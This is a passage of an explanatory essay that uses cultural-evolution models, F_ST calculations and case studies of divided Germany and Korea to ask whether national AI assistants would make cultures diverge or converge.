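# Would culture-specific AI models make cultures diverge or converge?

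## What it would mean for cultures to diverge or converge

A culture-specific assistant is an AI assistant trained or tuned to speak and judge like members of one nation, language group or culture. A shared assistant serves many cultures with the same default style and values. Governments and companies are now building culture-specific assistants. If these become widely used, their effect on the differences between societies will depend on how people pick up words, habits and norms from one another, which the field of cultural evolution studies.

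In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese and American employees tasks such as emailing a boss to ask for three days off at short notice for a friend's wedding, with AI drafts in two styles. In the direct draft, the writer explains that missing the wedding "is truly not an option for me" and lists the work already under way to cover the absence. In the indirect draft, the writer apologises five times, calls the request selfish and humbly asks for permission. The direct style is closer to how Americans write to a superior, and the indirect style is closer to how Japanese people do. Participants' emails moved towards whichever draft they saw.

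Suppose both workers use one shared assistant whose default is American directness. The Chicago email barely changes, while the Tokyo email loses most of its apologies. If each worker instead uses an assistant tuned to their own country, the two emails stay as different as custom makes them. But the Japanese assistant also adds the five apologies to emails from Japanese employees who are blunt by temperament, and the American assistant makes deferential Americans' emails brisk. The difference between the countries remains, but the differences among people within each country shrink.

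### Three outcomes and two comparisons

Over many years of such emails, societies could grow apart, grow more alike, or stop changing. They could stop changing because a language model learns from text that people have already written, so people who copy an assistant could keep a habit they would otherwise have dropped.

Whether any of this counts as divergence depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Japan and the United States would lie 2 points apart on some scale of indirectness if nobody used AI, 1.5 points apart if each country used its own assistant, and 0.5 points apart if everyone used a shared one. A critic could correctly say that culture-specific assistants make the countries more alike than they would be without AI, while a minister could correctly say that they preserve more of the national style than a shared assistant would. Much of the disagreement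 about national AI could be about which comparison to make. A government that expects its citizens to use some assistant anyway will care mostly about the comparison with a shared one.

Cultures also change without assistants. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the World Values Survey, in which people in dozens of countries have answered the same questions since 1981. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent round, 18% and 49% did, so the gap grew from 7 points to 31. If some technology had kept both countries at their first answers, the gap would still be 7 points. An assistant that holds norms in place can therefore work against divergence or convergence, depending on whether societies were already moving apart or together.

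### How cultural evolution describes culture

Researchers in the field treat a culture as a population of cultural variants, which are alternative words, habits, beliefs or norms that people can learn from others. For example, opening an email with an apology and opening it with the request are two variants. People pass variants on through social learning, which includes imitation and teaching. The culture changes as several forces make some variants more common and others rarer.

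Chance, or drift, is one of them, because each person learns from a limited number of others. If the only two singers who know a verse happen to take no pupils, a village loses the verse, however good it was. Conformity makes people disproportionately likely to adopt whatever is already common. In an example from *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi, 2018), when 70% of the people a learner observes have some trait, an unbiased copier adopts it with a probability of 70%, and a conformist with a higher one. Payoff-biased copying means copying people who are visibly successful, as when a farmer switches to the seed of the neighbour with the best harvest. Content bias favours ideas that are easier to remember or to like, whoever holds them. In oral traditions, for example, rhythmic metre helps stories survive retelling (Jansson, 2026, *The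 dynamics of cultural systems*). Migration carries variants along with people. A family that moves from Osaka to Seattle brings its way of refusing a request, which slightly changes the mix of habits there.

These forces have different effects on how much societies differ. Chance tends to make groups with little contact diverge, while migration tends to make groups more alike. Conformity preserves whatever the local majority already does. Payoff and content can have either effect. They push societies towards sameness if every society admires the same role models and likes the same stories, but they need not if tastes and circumstances differ.

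Cultural attraction theory, a rival school that Jansson describes, emphasizes transformation over copying and choosing among variants: people rebuild what they hear, and their versions end up similar because they rebuild in similar directions. An AI assistant does something similar when it turns a user's rough notes into a finished email. Jansson's own objection to the copying-and-choosing view is that variants are not independent of each other. Ripped jeans once signalled punk and later fashion, because the things around them had changed, and Americans who accept human-caused climate change also tend to favour gun regulation, though neither belief implies the other. Counting separate variants is still the most workable measure available, but a change in one variant can change others.

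### Measuring the difference: cultural F_ST

The standard measure of how far a trait divides societies is cultural F_ST, which researchers adapted from population genetics. It is the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups:

cultural F_ST = variance between groups ÷ total variance

A value of 0 means that knowing someone's society doesn't help you predict which variant they hold. A value of 1 means that everyone within a society holds the same variant and the societies differ. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, apply the formula to surveys by treating each question as a gene and each answer as a version of that gene, then averaging over all the questions.

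Suppose that in one country 70% of employees begin a request to their boss with an apology, and in another country of equal size 30% do. The overall share is 50%, and each country differs from it by 0.2, so the variance between countries is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For a yes-or-no trait, the total variance is the share of people who have it times the share who don't, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Cultural F_ST is the fraction of the total variance that lies between countries, or 0.04 ÷ 0.25 = 0.16. The other 84% of the variation is within the countries, even though any visitor would notice the difference between them within a week.

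(Anyone who instead uses the formula for categorical answers that Muthukrishna and colleagues print will get twice this figure, because it divides by the number of groups minus one. Dividing by the number of groups keeps the maximum at 1, where their own illustrations put it.)

F_ST shrinks faster than the gap between the two shares. If the shares were 60% and 40%, the gap would halve, but F_ST would fall by three quarters, to 0.04. In the example of obedient children in Australia and Pakistan, the same calculation gives about 0.005 for the first answers and 0.11 for the latest.

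Measured values are mostly low. The usual reference point is an average of about 0.08 for World Values Survey items, which Mesoudi takes from a 2009 study by Bell, Richerson and McElreath. That study compared neighbouring countries, so the average does not describe the distance between countries like Sweden and Yemen. If two countries together split evenly on a yes-or-no question, 0.08 means that about 64% answer yes in one and 36% in the other. Using later rounds of the survey, Muthukrishna and colleagues put the distance from the United States at 0.026 for Canada, 0.115 for Japan and 0.234 for Egypt. These values are probably too low, because the researchers merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" to avoid counting national habits of answering as differences of belief. Merging them also hides real differences in how strongly people in two countries hold the same view.

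Values for individual traits also vary widely around the average. Mesoudi cites a study of various attitudes with values from 0.008 to 0.612, and suggests 0.1 as a reasonable benchmark. The measure has also been used outside opinion surveys. Versions of a single folktale gave a value of 0.09, and *Why cultural distance can promote or impede group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) lists other applications, including music and chimpanzee tool use.

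How much cultures differ also depends on where one draws the boundaries between groups. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) asked 759 herders from four peoples in northern Kenya, the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, about 49 social norms. F_ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people and between the grazing territories of one of the peoples, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples. Some of these peoples differ more than the United States and Japan do, even though they live in one country, but the comparison is loose because the questions were not the same.

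Using survey data, Muthukrishna and colleagues also found an average cultural distance of 0.11 between regions of India, 0.09 between regions of the European Union, 0.05 within China and only 0.01 within the United States. On this measure, Indian regions differ from each other about as much as Japan differs from the United States. An assistant tuned to "Indian culture" has to serve all of these regions, and if it is tuned to their average, it may affect them much as a shared assistant affects the world's cultures.

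### Why the share of variation can mislead

Cultural F_ST is a ratio, so it can rise for two reasons. The averages of two societies may move apart, or people within each society may become more alike while the averages stay the same. This distinction is important for claims about AI assistants.

A graded trait shows this best, because with a yes-or-no trait the share of people who say yes also determines the variation within the group. Suppose emails are scored for indirectness from 0 to 10, and Americans average 4 and Japanese 6, with a standard deviation of 2 within each country. Each country's average is 1 point from the joint average, so the variance between countries is 1. The variance within each is 4, so F_ST is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.20. Now suppose everyone uses an assistant and ends up midway between their own habit and the assistant's draft. The shared assistant's drafts always score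 4, the American average. The culture-specific assistants' drafts score 4 in the United States and 6 in Japan.

| | US average | Japanese average | Gap | Standard deviation inside each country | Cultural F_ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| One shared assistant | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Culture-specific assistants | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The shared assistant halved the distance between the countries' averages but left F_ST unchanged, while the culture-specific assistants raised F_ST without changing the distance. Someone who looked only at F_ST would therefore conclude that the culture-specific assistants had driven the countries apart, and someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the shared one had brought them together. Neither measure would show that individuality fell by the same amount in both cases. The example assumes that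 each national assistant reproduces its country's average exactly and that all users give way to the same degree. Real assistants and users may well do neither, but F_ST would still be ambiguous.

Measured values of F_ST leave a lot of room for this effect. If F_ST is around 0.08, about 92% of the variation lies within countries. An assistant that pulls people towards their national average reduces that variation, so it can raise F_ST substantially without moving the countries' averages further apart.

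Two cultures can have similar averages but differ in how much their members vary. Brazil scores 38 and Turkey 37 on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's individualism scale, which is widely used in cross-cultural research, and the two countries also score similarly on most of his other scales. Yet beliefs and values vary more among Brazilians than among Turks, as Muthukrishna and colleagues point out. They therefore preferred F_ST, which takes account of the whole distribution of answers. F_ST is a good choice for describing how distinct two populations are at one moment. To follow change over time, it is safer to measure the spread of country averages separately from the differences among people within a country, as Jackson and Medvedev do. They found that countries' average values have diverged, but F_ST for the same questions may not have risen with them.

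### Wording and values

Indirectness in emails is a visible surface trait. Beliefs about what an employee owes a superior are norms, which may change at a different rate or not at all. A Tokyo worker who sends a curt AI draft when busy may still hold the same beliefs about what employees owe their superiors.

The clearest evidence so far that AI narrows variation concerns linguistic form. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which covers more than 880,000 texts, found that language models kept the core content of the writing they polished but cut the variance in its complexity by 21–50%. Theoretical work is often limited to form too. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models how writers and assistants adapt to one another, and explicitly leaves out convergence in content, reasoning or perspective. Neither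 paper shows that people who write alike come to think alike.

Evidence from before AI supports that caution. Jackson and Medvedev note that globalisation and imperialism have made languages and religions more uniform across the world, but national values have moved apart in recent decades. They compared 76 countries on 40 survey questions and found that the country averages spread out on 27 of them between 1981 and 2022. The spread more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Neighbouring countries, however, grew more similar to each other.

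Deep cultural traits do not necessarily change later or more slowly than surface ones. In research on British Bangladeshis that Mesoudi reviews, the children of immigrants were about as religious as their parents and had about as much contact with family. But on two deep traits, how collectivist they were and whether they explained behaviour by character or by circumstances, they had moved around halfway towards other Britons.

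Politeness has features of both kinds of trait, which is partly why the email case is hard to judge. An apology to the boss is a string of words that researchers can count, but it also acknowledges rank. Sakai and colleagues raise the possibility that changes in the wording of emails could change the attitudes behind it, because each message also shapes what its recipient comes to expect. For example, a Japanese manager who receives enough requests without apologies may stop expecting them.

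## How isolated populations grow apart

If employees in Tokyo and Chicago never read each other's emails, their writing styles would grow apart through drift alone. How quickly this happens depends on how many people there are to learn from.

### Random copying

In the simplest model, which geneticists call the Wright-Fisher model, a group has N members. At each step, every member picks someone at random from the previous step's group and copies that person's variant. A step might last a month for slang and a generation for ways of raising children. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) adapts the model to things that people learn from one another.

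Whoever the first of two members copies, the second has one chance in N of copying the same person. If they copy different people, those two may themselves have had a common source at an earlier step. Let f be the probability that two members' variants go back to one person since the group became isolated. It starts at 0 and then follows

f at step t = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × f at step t − 1

which adds up to

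f = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^t

If many isolated groups start with the same mix of variants, f is also the expected cultural F_ST between them. It reaches one half after 69 steps for villages of 100 people, 693 steps for towns of 1,000, and about 693,000 steps for countries of a million. On average, drift reduces variation within groups and increases it between them, so when F_ST reaches one half, each group has half the variation it started with.

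Contact limits how far this goes. Suppose each member copies somebody from outside with probability m, the migration rate, and that these outsiders belong to many different groups. Two members can then have a recent common source only if neither of them copied an outsider, which has a probability of (1 − m)². Drift and migration balance when f no longer changes from one step to the next:

f = (1 − m)² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × f]

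When m is small, solving this for f gives approximately

F_ST ≈ 1/(1 + 2Nm)

Nm is the number of members who copy an outsider at each step. When m = 0.001, one person in a group of 1,000 copies an outsider per step, and F_ST settles near 0.33. In a country of a million, a thousand people do, and F_ST settles near 0.0005.

By the same formula, drift could hold F_ST at 0.08, the average between neighbouring countries, only if fewer than six people in each country copied a foreigner at each step. No real neighbours are that isolated, so drift among millions of equally influential people barely separates nations.

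### One source that everybody copies

Some people are more influential than others. To account for this, Deffner and colleagues use effective population size, which here means the effective number of sources. It is the number of equally copied people who would produce as much drift as the real, unequal pattern of copying. If only 50 people in a population of 1,000 are copied at each step, the effective number is 50, and if everyone learns from a single person, it is 1.

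Suppose that everyone in a country of N people copies from a single source, such as a textbook, a broadcaster or an AI assistant, a share c of the time, and that the source gives everyone the same variant at any one step. Two people both copy from it with probability c². The probability that they copy from the same ordinary source instead is (1 − c)²/N, which is negligible when N is large. The effective number of sources is therefore about 1/c². With c = 0.1, a country of a million people drifts about as fast as a country of 100 people would without the shared source.

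The general formula that Deffner and colleagues use also gives about 100. It divides N − 1, where N is the population size, by the variance in the number of learners per member. If one source has 100,000 learners in a population of a million, the variance is about 10,000, and a million divided by 10,000 is 100.

The table applies the migration formula to a country of a million.

| Share of copying from the one source | Effective number of sources | F_ST if m = 0.001 | F_ST if m = 0.01 |
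|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

If contact with outsiders is rare, a source that accounts for a tenth of all copying therefore takes the country from almost no separation to nearly complete separation.

Variety inside the country falls too. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape*, a simulation study of cultural diversity, uses a standard result from genetics in which diversity depends on 2 × the effective number × μ, where μ is the probability that a learner introduces a new variant. It follows that two people in an isolated country hold the same variant with a probability of about 1/(1 + 2 × effective number × μ). If μ is 0.001, this probability is 0.0005 when a million people are equally influential and 0.83 when one source accounts for a tenth of the copying.

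These numbers depend on assumptions that an AI assistant may not meet. If it gives ten different answers equally often, instead of one, the effective number rises from 100 to about 1,000 and F_ST at m = 0.001 falls to 0.33. An assistant that reproduced the full mix of habits in its society would add almost no drift. The result also reverses if other countries use the same assistant to the same extent, because people in Lima and Oslo are then equally likely to copy it, and it would move all the countries together. National assistants that share a base model and therefore many of their answers would be somewhere in between.

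The calculation also assumes that the source draws its variant again from its own society at each step. An assistant that gives the same answer year after year would pull people steadily toward that answer rather than cause drift. With c = 0.1 and no contact with outsiders, the share of people who hold any other variant shrinks by a tenth per step and halves in about seven steps. Whether countries end up different then depends on whether their assistants' fixed answers differ.

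### Small groups and new settlements

Few real groups are small enough for chance to matter. Harrington, Gubian and colleagues (2019) studied one such group in *Phonetic change in an Antarctic winter*. They recorded 11 of the 26 people who spent the same winter at a British research station, where nobody could arrive or leave. Eight of the 11 had grown up in England, and the others came from the United States, Germany and Iceland. The 11 read out a list of words in September 2017, when they barely knew each other, and four more times between March and August 2018. The researchers then measured the resonances of four vowels.

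Within a few months, the speakers had become more alike in how they pronounced three of the vowels, and those who started furthest from the group's average moved most towards it. The group's average also changed, because speakers began to pronounce the vowel in "flow" further forward in the mouth. Scientific American describes this shift as a very slight change in the second syllable of "window".

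Harrington and colleagues tested whether conversation alone could do this by simulating 11 speakers, each starting from one real person's recordings, who exchanged words at random and adjusted to what they heard. The simulation predicted the direction of the changes better than chance but overestimated the size of some of them.

The study was small and had no comparison group at home, where English speakers have also been moving some of these vowels forward for decades. It had only one recording from before the journey, so a speaker who sounded unusual that day would later seem to have moved towards the group. The study is good evidence that adults' accents can shift within months, but weaker evidence about why this group's accents shifted in the direction they did.

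Settlement adds a second kind of chance, because a small group rarely carries the same mix of variants as the society it left. In the nineteenth century, a few families from Britain, St Helena, the United States and elsewhere settled on Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic. Their descendants speak a dialect that combines features of several varieties of English and matches none of them.

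Founders' influence can last long after a population has grown. Deffner and colleagues give the example of a population of 1,000 that shrank to 10 people ten generations ago and then recovered. Its effective size is only about 92. If one learner in ten introduces a new variant, the model predicts 41 variants in this population and 223 in a stable one of only 500 people. The researchers caution that culture may recover from such a bottleneck much faster than genes, because people can invent or borrow variants within a lifetime.

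Chance doesn't explain the rise of New Zealand English well. Settlers from all over Britain and Ireland arrived in large numbers from the 1840s, and within about two generations their descendants had a recognisable accent. The linguist Peter Trudgill argues that children simply imitated each other, and that the accent could form without anyone wanting to sound like a New Zealander. Gareth Baxter and colleagues modelled this account mathematically in 2009 and concluded that it could not be enough. This fits the formulas above, since in a population of that size, copying without any preference takes far too long to settle on one variant.

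In *Languages Evolve in Punctuational Bursts* (2008), Quentin Atkinson and colleagues estimated that between 10% and 33% of the vocabulary differences among Bantu, Indo-European and Austronesian languages arose in rapid bursts around the times when languages split. A small group of founders could cause such a burst, but so could people who deliberately change their speech to distinguish themselves from their neighbours. Researchers can't tell which happened from word lists alone.

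Chance also has less influence on a practice when a bad choice has serious consequences. Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich (2008) compared canoe designs across Polynesian societies and found that decorative features had changed faster than those that affected how a canoe performed at sea. They attribute this to natural selection, since a badly attached outrigger can drown the crew, while a carving on the prow can take any form. Later voyages could also have produced some of this pattern if islanders copied each other's best outriggers. Small isolated groups may even lose useful skills, as some researchers argue happened in Tasmania. In emails requesting leave, chance would have more influence on whether people open with an apology if bosses grant the leave either way than if requests without one fail.

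### East and West Germany

Germany and Korea are more useful comparisons for national AI, because in both countries a border split tens of millions of people who shared a language. Chance can't explain how the two sides then grew apart. About 18 million people lived in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. If they had copied each other at random once a year for the 41 years of division, with no contact with the West, F_ST (the share of variation that lies between groups) would have risen by about two millionths.

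*Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared East and West Germans after reunification in 1990, using a large household survey called the German Socio-Economic Panel. The survey asked respondents who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. East Germans were more likely to say the state should, and the difference was largest among older people. The economists expected the two populations' preferences to take one to two generations to converge.

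In the survey's 1997 round, East Germans were between 15 and 18 percentage points more likely to favour the state than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs and families. If overall opinion was split about evenly, that gap corresponds to an F_ST between 0.02 and 0.03, close to the average distance between the United States and Canada across many survey questions. Germany had been reunified for seven years by then, so the gap may have been larger in 1990. Still, despite the opposed economic systems and fortified border that had separated the two populations, the great majority of the variation was within each one.

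#### Differences from before the division

Some of the gap between East and West Germans may be older than the two states. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) point out in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* that the Allies drew the border along the boundaries of old states and provinces, and that the regions on either side already differed in 1925. About a fifth of the East's population then moved to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left were better educated and more often self-employed than West Germans, and they probably liked communism less than those who stayed. About half a million people moved the other way, including some convinced communists.

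The table compares prewar differences with those found after reunification in the studies that Becker and colleagues reviewed. The prewar figures are for the areas that later became the two states.

| | Before the division | After reunification | Has the gap closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the state | Left-wing parties won 40.6% in the East and 25.4% in the West (1924) | East Germans want the state to do more | Partly |
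| Women and work | 38.5% of women in the East and 32.5% in the West were in non-domestic employment (1925) | East Germans have more egalitarian views | No |
| Births outside marriage | 10.0% in the East, 6.7% in the West (1937) | 58.1% in the East, 26.5% in the West (2009) | No, it is much wider than before the war |
| Trust in other people | No direct measure, but Protestants in the East took communion less often | East Germans trust others less | No |
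| Trust in institutions | No measure | The two populations differed at first | Yes |

The objection is serious, but it applies to some traits more than others. The pre-war gap in births outside marriage may explain why the East had a higher rate than the West in 2009. It can't easily explain the size of the difference, because the odds of a birth being outside marriage were about one and a half times as high in the East in 1937 and almost four times as high in 2009. For attitudes to the role of the state, the age pattern suggests that the regime had an effect. Old regional differences alone would give no obvious reason for the gap to be widest among people who had spent the most years under communism.

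Becker and colleagues argue that comparing East and West after 1990 often overestimates how much communism changed attitudes, though they do not dispute that it changed them. They find the evidence stronger where researchers compared people who had spent more and fewer years under the regime, or where attitudes converged after the regime ended.

#### After the border opened

East and West Germans' attitudes to the state converged quickly at first and then much more slowly. Between the 1997 and 2002 rounds of the panel, the gaps on the five questions shrank by 4 to 7 percentage points. Over the next fifteen years, only the gap on support for the unemployed narrowed by a statistically significant amount. If the 2002 to 2017 trend continued in a straight line, the two groups would agree about support for the sick roughly a century after 2017. This extrapolation should not be taken as a forecast,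 but a century is much longer than one to two generations.

Part of the convergence came from West Germans, the larger and richer population, who became more favourable to state support between 1997 and 2017. Most of the narrowing after 2002 came from younger people entering the survey as older ones left it. The same individuals, asked again in 2017, showed no statistically significant further convergence.

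Contact with the other population did not completely remove the difference in attitudes, even among the young. Germans born in the 1990s to at least one East German parent still tended to want a larger role for the state, although the difference was statistically significant on only two of the five questions. Being born in the eastern states made no detectable difference by itself, which suggests that parents passed on the old attitudes more effectively than neighbours or schools did. These results come from fewer than 900 people.

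Differences in how willing people are to share with strangers have proved at least as durable. In a study that Becker and colleagues review, researchers ran the same solidarity experiments with students in the eastern city of Magdeburg and the western city of Essen in 1995 and again in 2009. The East Germans were less willing to share both times, and the gap had not narrowed. West Germans who studied in the East behaved more like their East German classmates. They may have adapted to local norms, or people who already had similar attitudes may have been more willing to move there.

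### North and South Korea

Korea has been divided for about twice as long as Germany was, with much less contact. The two sides also began with more in common. *Do Institutions Affect Social Preferences?* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2013) reports that Korea had been a single kingdom for over a thousand years and that incomes in the north and south were similar before the split. It describes migration between the two halves as very limited, but hundreds of thousands of northerners fled south between 1945 and the end of the Korean War in 1953, so the objection about who left applies here too.

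#### Words

*Learning How to Translate North Korean through South Korean* (2022) notes that northern and southern Korean have kept the same grammar, but much of the vocabulary has changed. The Asia Business Daily's *The Squid We Know Is 'Octopus' in the North* reports that a joint dictionary project compared the two countries' standard dictionaries in 2016 and found that 38% of everyday words were used differently. Language Log's *Is Korean diverging into two languages?* quotes an estimate that a third of the words spoken on the streets of Seoul and Pyongyang differ, and up to two thirds in business and official settings.

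Much of this divergence was deliberate. Melbourne Asia Review's *Do you speak North Korean or South Korean?* describes how North Korea removed Chinese characters from nearly all its publications in 1949. In the 1960s its leader, Kim Il-sung, called for native Korean words to replace those borrowed from Japanese, English and Chinese. The northern word for a flood became "big water", and the word for a music record became "sound disk". South Korea mostly let public taste shape its language, and its speakers adopted many English words.

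The South therefore contributed to the gap too. Even if northern speech had stayed as it was in 1945, the two varieties would have diverged, because southerners' vocabulary was becoming more like the rest of the world's. Comparing only the two Koreas shows divergence, but including the United States would show the South converging with it while diverging from the North.

Planned words often failed, even under North Korea's tight control. Between 1974 and 1978, the country tried to introduce some 50,000 of them. Planners later cut the list to 25,000, and about 10,200, a fifth of the original number, appeared in the standard dictionary of 1986. People may not have used all of those. The Korea Times' *Beyond stereotypes* (2026), an article about a book on northern speech by Jeong So-un, gives the example of an official term for a hamburger that meant "ground-beef layered bread". North Koreans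 kept calling it a hamburger, and the official term eventually became non-standard.

The government has since relied on punishment as well. Under a law North Korea passed about three years before the article appeared, people who speak in a southern style can face penalties as severe as execution. The state also treats regional dialects as bad manners and tries to eliminate them. The government is thus trying to make speech more uniform within North Korea and more different from speech in the South.

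Some comparisons may exaggerate the gap. *Open Korean Historical Corpus* (2025) tested the tokenizers of four language models, the components that break text into familiar pieces. For most of them, the share of unrecognised text was 3 to 51 times higher in North Korean material than in South Korean material. But the North Korean sample was state news and the South Korean one was ordinary web pages, and the researchers warn that topic and genre may explain part of the difference.

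In *Beyond News and Documentaries*, Lee and Kim (2026) compared North Korean news broadcasts with North Korean comedy shows and found that the two genres shared only nine of their thirty most common verbs. Studies of state media may therefore overstate how much language differs between the two Koreas, because newsreaders speak differently from other people. South Koreans also collect funny northern words that, as The Korea Times reports, few people in the North use.

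In one study that Melbourne Asia Review cites, over 70% of refugees from the North reported considerable or great difficulty with language in the South, and they ranked it as their biggest obstacle. Only 3.3% of South Korean experts on the North thought that language caused friction. When contact resumes on such unequal terms, one side does nearly all the converging. Many refugees try to lose their accents, and some pass themselves off as ethnic Koreans from China.

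#### Values

Nobody can survey a representative sample of North Koreans, so economists have studied people who left. Kim and colleagues gave North Korean refugees and South Korean students money to divide between themselves and an anonymous partner. When the partner came from their own group, 30% of the South Koreans kept everything, compared with 4% of the North Koreans, most of whom preferred to split the money equally. In a second game that measured trust, the two groups did not differ after the researchers adjusted for the refugees' greater generosity.

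Refugees who had arrived in the South within the previous year and a half behaved much like a second group, university students who had lived there longer. The researchers take this as a sign that such preferences persist. They may be right, but the second group was also younger and better educated, which might have hidden an effect of living in the South.

In *A Tale of Two Koreas*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with 161 refugees and 161 South Koreans who were not students. Some participants received the money as a gift, and others earned it by taking a reasoning test. South Koreans were 16 percentage points more likely to keep everything when they had earned it. Earning the money made no clear difference for the refugees, which suggests they had a different idea of what counts as one's own. They gave away a larger share when the money came from a pool that both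 partners had earned.

Refugees who had taken part in market activity in the North behaved more selfishly than those who had not. The state's food distribution system collapsed in the mid-1990s, and many people had to trade to survive. The difference may mean that a change in how people earn a living can alter norms of sharing within a generation, without contact with another culture. Or more self-interested people may have been quicker to start trading.

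All these results depend on who leaves North Korea. Women and people from the border provinces are over-represented among refugees. Both research teams argue that people who chose to move to the South probably resemble southerners more than other North Koreans do, so the true gap is at least as large as the one they measured. That is plausible for political opinions but less clearly so for generosity. Hunger, flight and dependence on others could all have affected how generous the refugees are.

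The German and Korean results also differ, with people from the communist side sharing more in the Korean experiments and less in the German ones. The games and participants were different, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to believe that communism by itself has one predictable effect on how people treat strangers. The details of what each state did, and what happened after it failed to provide for its people, seem to have mattered more.

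### Where a national assistant fits

Korean language planning is the closest of these cases to a culture-specific assistant, because in both, one source offers the same wording to millions of people. The formula predicts a large effect if an assistant supplies a tenth of what people copy. But a tenth may be too high, since offering everybody the same variant doesn't make everybody copy it, as the "layered bread" example shows. Unlike a dictionary, though, an assistant puts its wording directly into the user's draft, where accepting it takes less effort than changing it.

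North Korea combined its word lists with a closed border, but most countries that build a national assistant will not close their borders. Their citizens will still travel, work for foreign companies and watch foreign series. If 5% of copying at each step came from outside, a source that accounts for a tenth of all copying would produce an F_ST of roughly 0.09 instead of 0.83. That difference would still be noticeable, about as large as the one already seen in surveys of neighbouring countries.

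The German differences came from the state's role in people's lives. East German women had jobs because the state encouraged them to, and people expected the state to provide because it was the only institution that could. An assistant that softens the wording of a request for leave doesn't change who pays for nurseries or pensions. It would come closer to the state's kind of influence if schools used it to mark essays, or if public offices used it to decide which applications sounded respectful enough, because people would have a practical reason to adopt its norms.

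The small team that chooses the texts and example answers for the first version of a national assistant also somewhat resembles a founding population. Its idea of proper Japanese or Hindi may be no more representative than the speech of the first families on Tristan da Cunha. If schoolchildren learn to write with that version, the team's choices could still affect how people write after the software is gone.

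How easily a country could undo such an influence probably depends on what had changed. The Antarctic recordings suggest that adults can shift their pronunciation in less than a year when the people around them speak differently. If users of a national assistant switched to another one, the phrases they had picked up from it might disappear about as fast. Attitudes they had taught their children would last longer, since Germans born after reunification still answer somewhat like their East German parents.

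## Migration and the pull of the local majority

Drift does little to make nations differ, and by the formulas above even slight contact with outsiders should keep them alike. Yet surveys find differences between neighbouring countries despite centuries of migration between them. The usual explanation in cultural evolution is that newcomers and their children adopt local ways, so the society does not take on all the habits they bring.

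### How mixing erases differences

The geneticist Sewall Wright described mixing with what is now called the island model. At each step, a share m of every society's members leave, and these migrants fill the empty places everywhere at random. Each society therefore receives a sample of the whole world. If a share p of its members held some variant before, the share afterwards is

p' = p(1 − m) + m × world average

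Each society's distance from the world average shrinks by the fraction m at every step. Cultural F_ST depends on the square of these distances, so it shrinks faster, halving about every three steps when m = 0.1. Nothing in the formula counteracts this, so even a little migration eventually gives every society the same mix.

Cultural differences can shrink without anyone moving. In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) imagine two neighbouring peoples with different ideas about the right bride price. In each, 95% of people learn the local view and 5% pick up the other people's, perhaps through marriage or just from talking to them. The paper gives the loss as 5% of the difference per generation, but it is 10% because both sides borrow. At that rate, half the difference is gone within seven generations.

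Many cultural boundaries have lasted longer than that. The Amish of Pennsylvania live among other Americans and deal with them constantly. In southern Sudan, the Nuer began to conquer neighbouring Dinka land after 1820. A century later, many of the conquered Dinka had taken up Nuer practices, but no Nuer had become Dinka. The two peoples had the same tools and similar land, so Henrich and Boyd conclude that the environment can't explain their differences.

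### What migrants keep and what they drop

Mesoudi reviews studies that compare migrants, their descendants and the rest of the population. People who moved after age 14 rarely assimilate completely. For example, non-Western migrants to Denmark, Norway and Sweden trust others much less than people born there do.

Migrants' descendants change more than the migrants themselves. One study followed 26 attitudes through four generations of migrants in the United States. Thirteen had moved at least halfway to American values by the second generation, and 23 had done so by the fourth. Attitudes related to trust changed more than family and moral values. Among US-born Tongan Americans, the estimated rate of change was close to zero for sibling adoption and 0.87 for the ranking of family lines.

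These figures don't show that societies can absorb migrants and stay as they are. Suppose a tenth of a society arrives from abroad with a foreign habit, and every child then copies a random adult. Nine in ten of the migrants' children will pick up the local habit, which is faster assimilation than most of these studies found. But one in ten of the locals' children will pick up the foreign one. The local habit's share stays at 90%, and the next wave of migrants will lower it. To keep its old norm, a society needs the common habit to spread to a larger share of learners than the share of adults who already have it. Studies of migrants alone can't show whether this happens, because it depends just as much on what the locals' children pick up.

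### Mesoudi's model, step by step

Conformist bias would supply the extra gain. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1985 that it can preserve differences between groups that exchange members. Henrich and Boyd then simulated its evolution in environments that vary over both time and place. Strong conformity evolved under most conditions. In every simulation with at least a little migration where people came to rely heavily on learning from others, they also became conformist.

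Neither work asked how much conformity it would take to preserve differences of the size that surveys find. Mesoudi's model does. It starts with five societies and five variants, and everyone in a society holds the same one, so F_ST is 1. Each step then has two parts:

1. A share m of people migrate, as in the island model.
2. Everyone, migrant or not, observes n randomly chosen people in their new society and adopts a variant. If a = 0, the chance of adopting a variant equals its share among those n people. If a = 1, the learner always adopts the most common one. Values in between mix the two rules.

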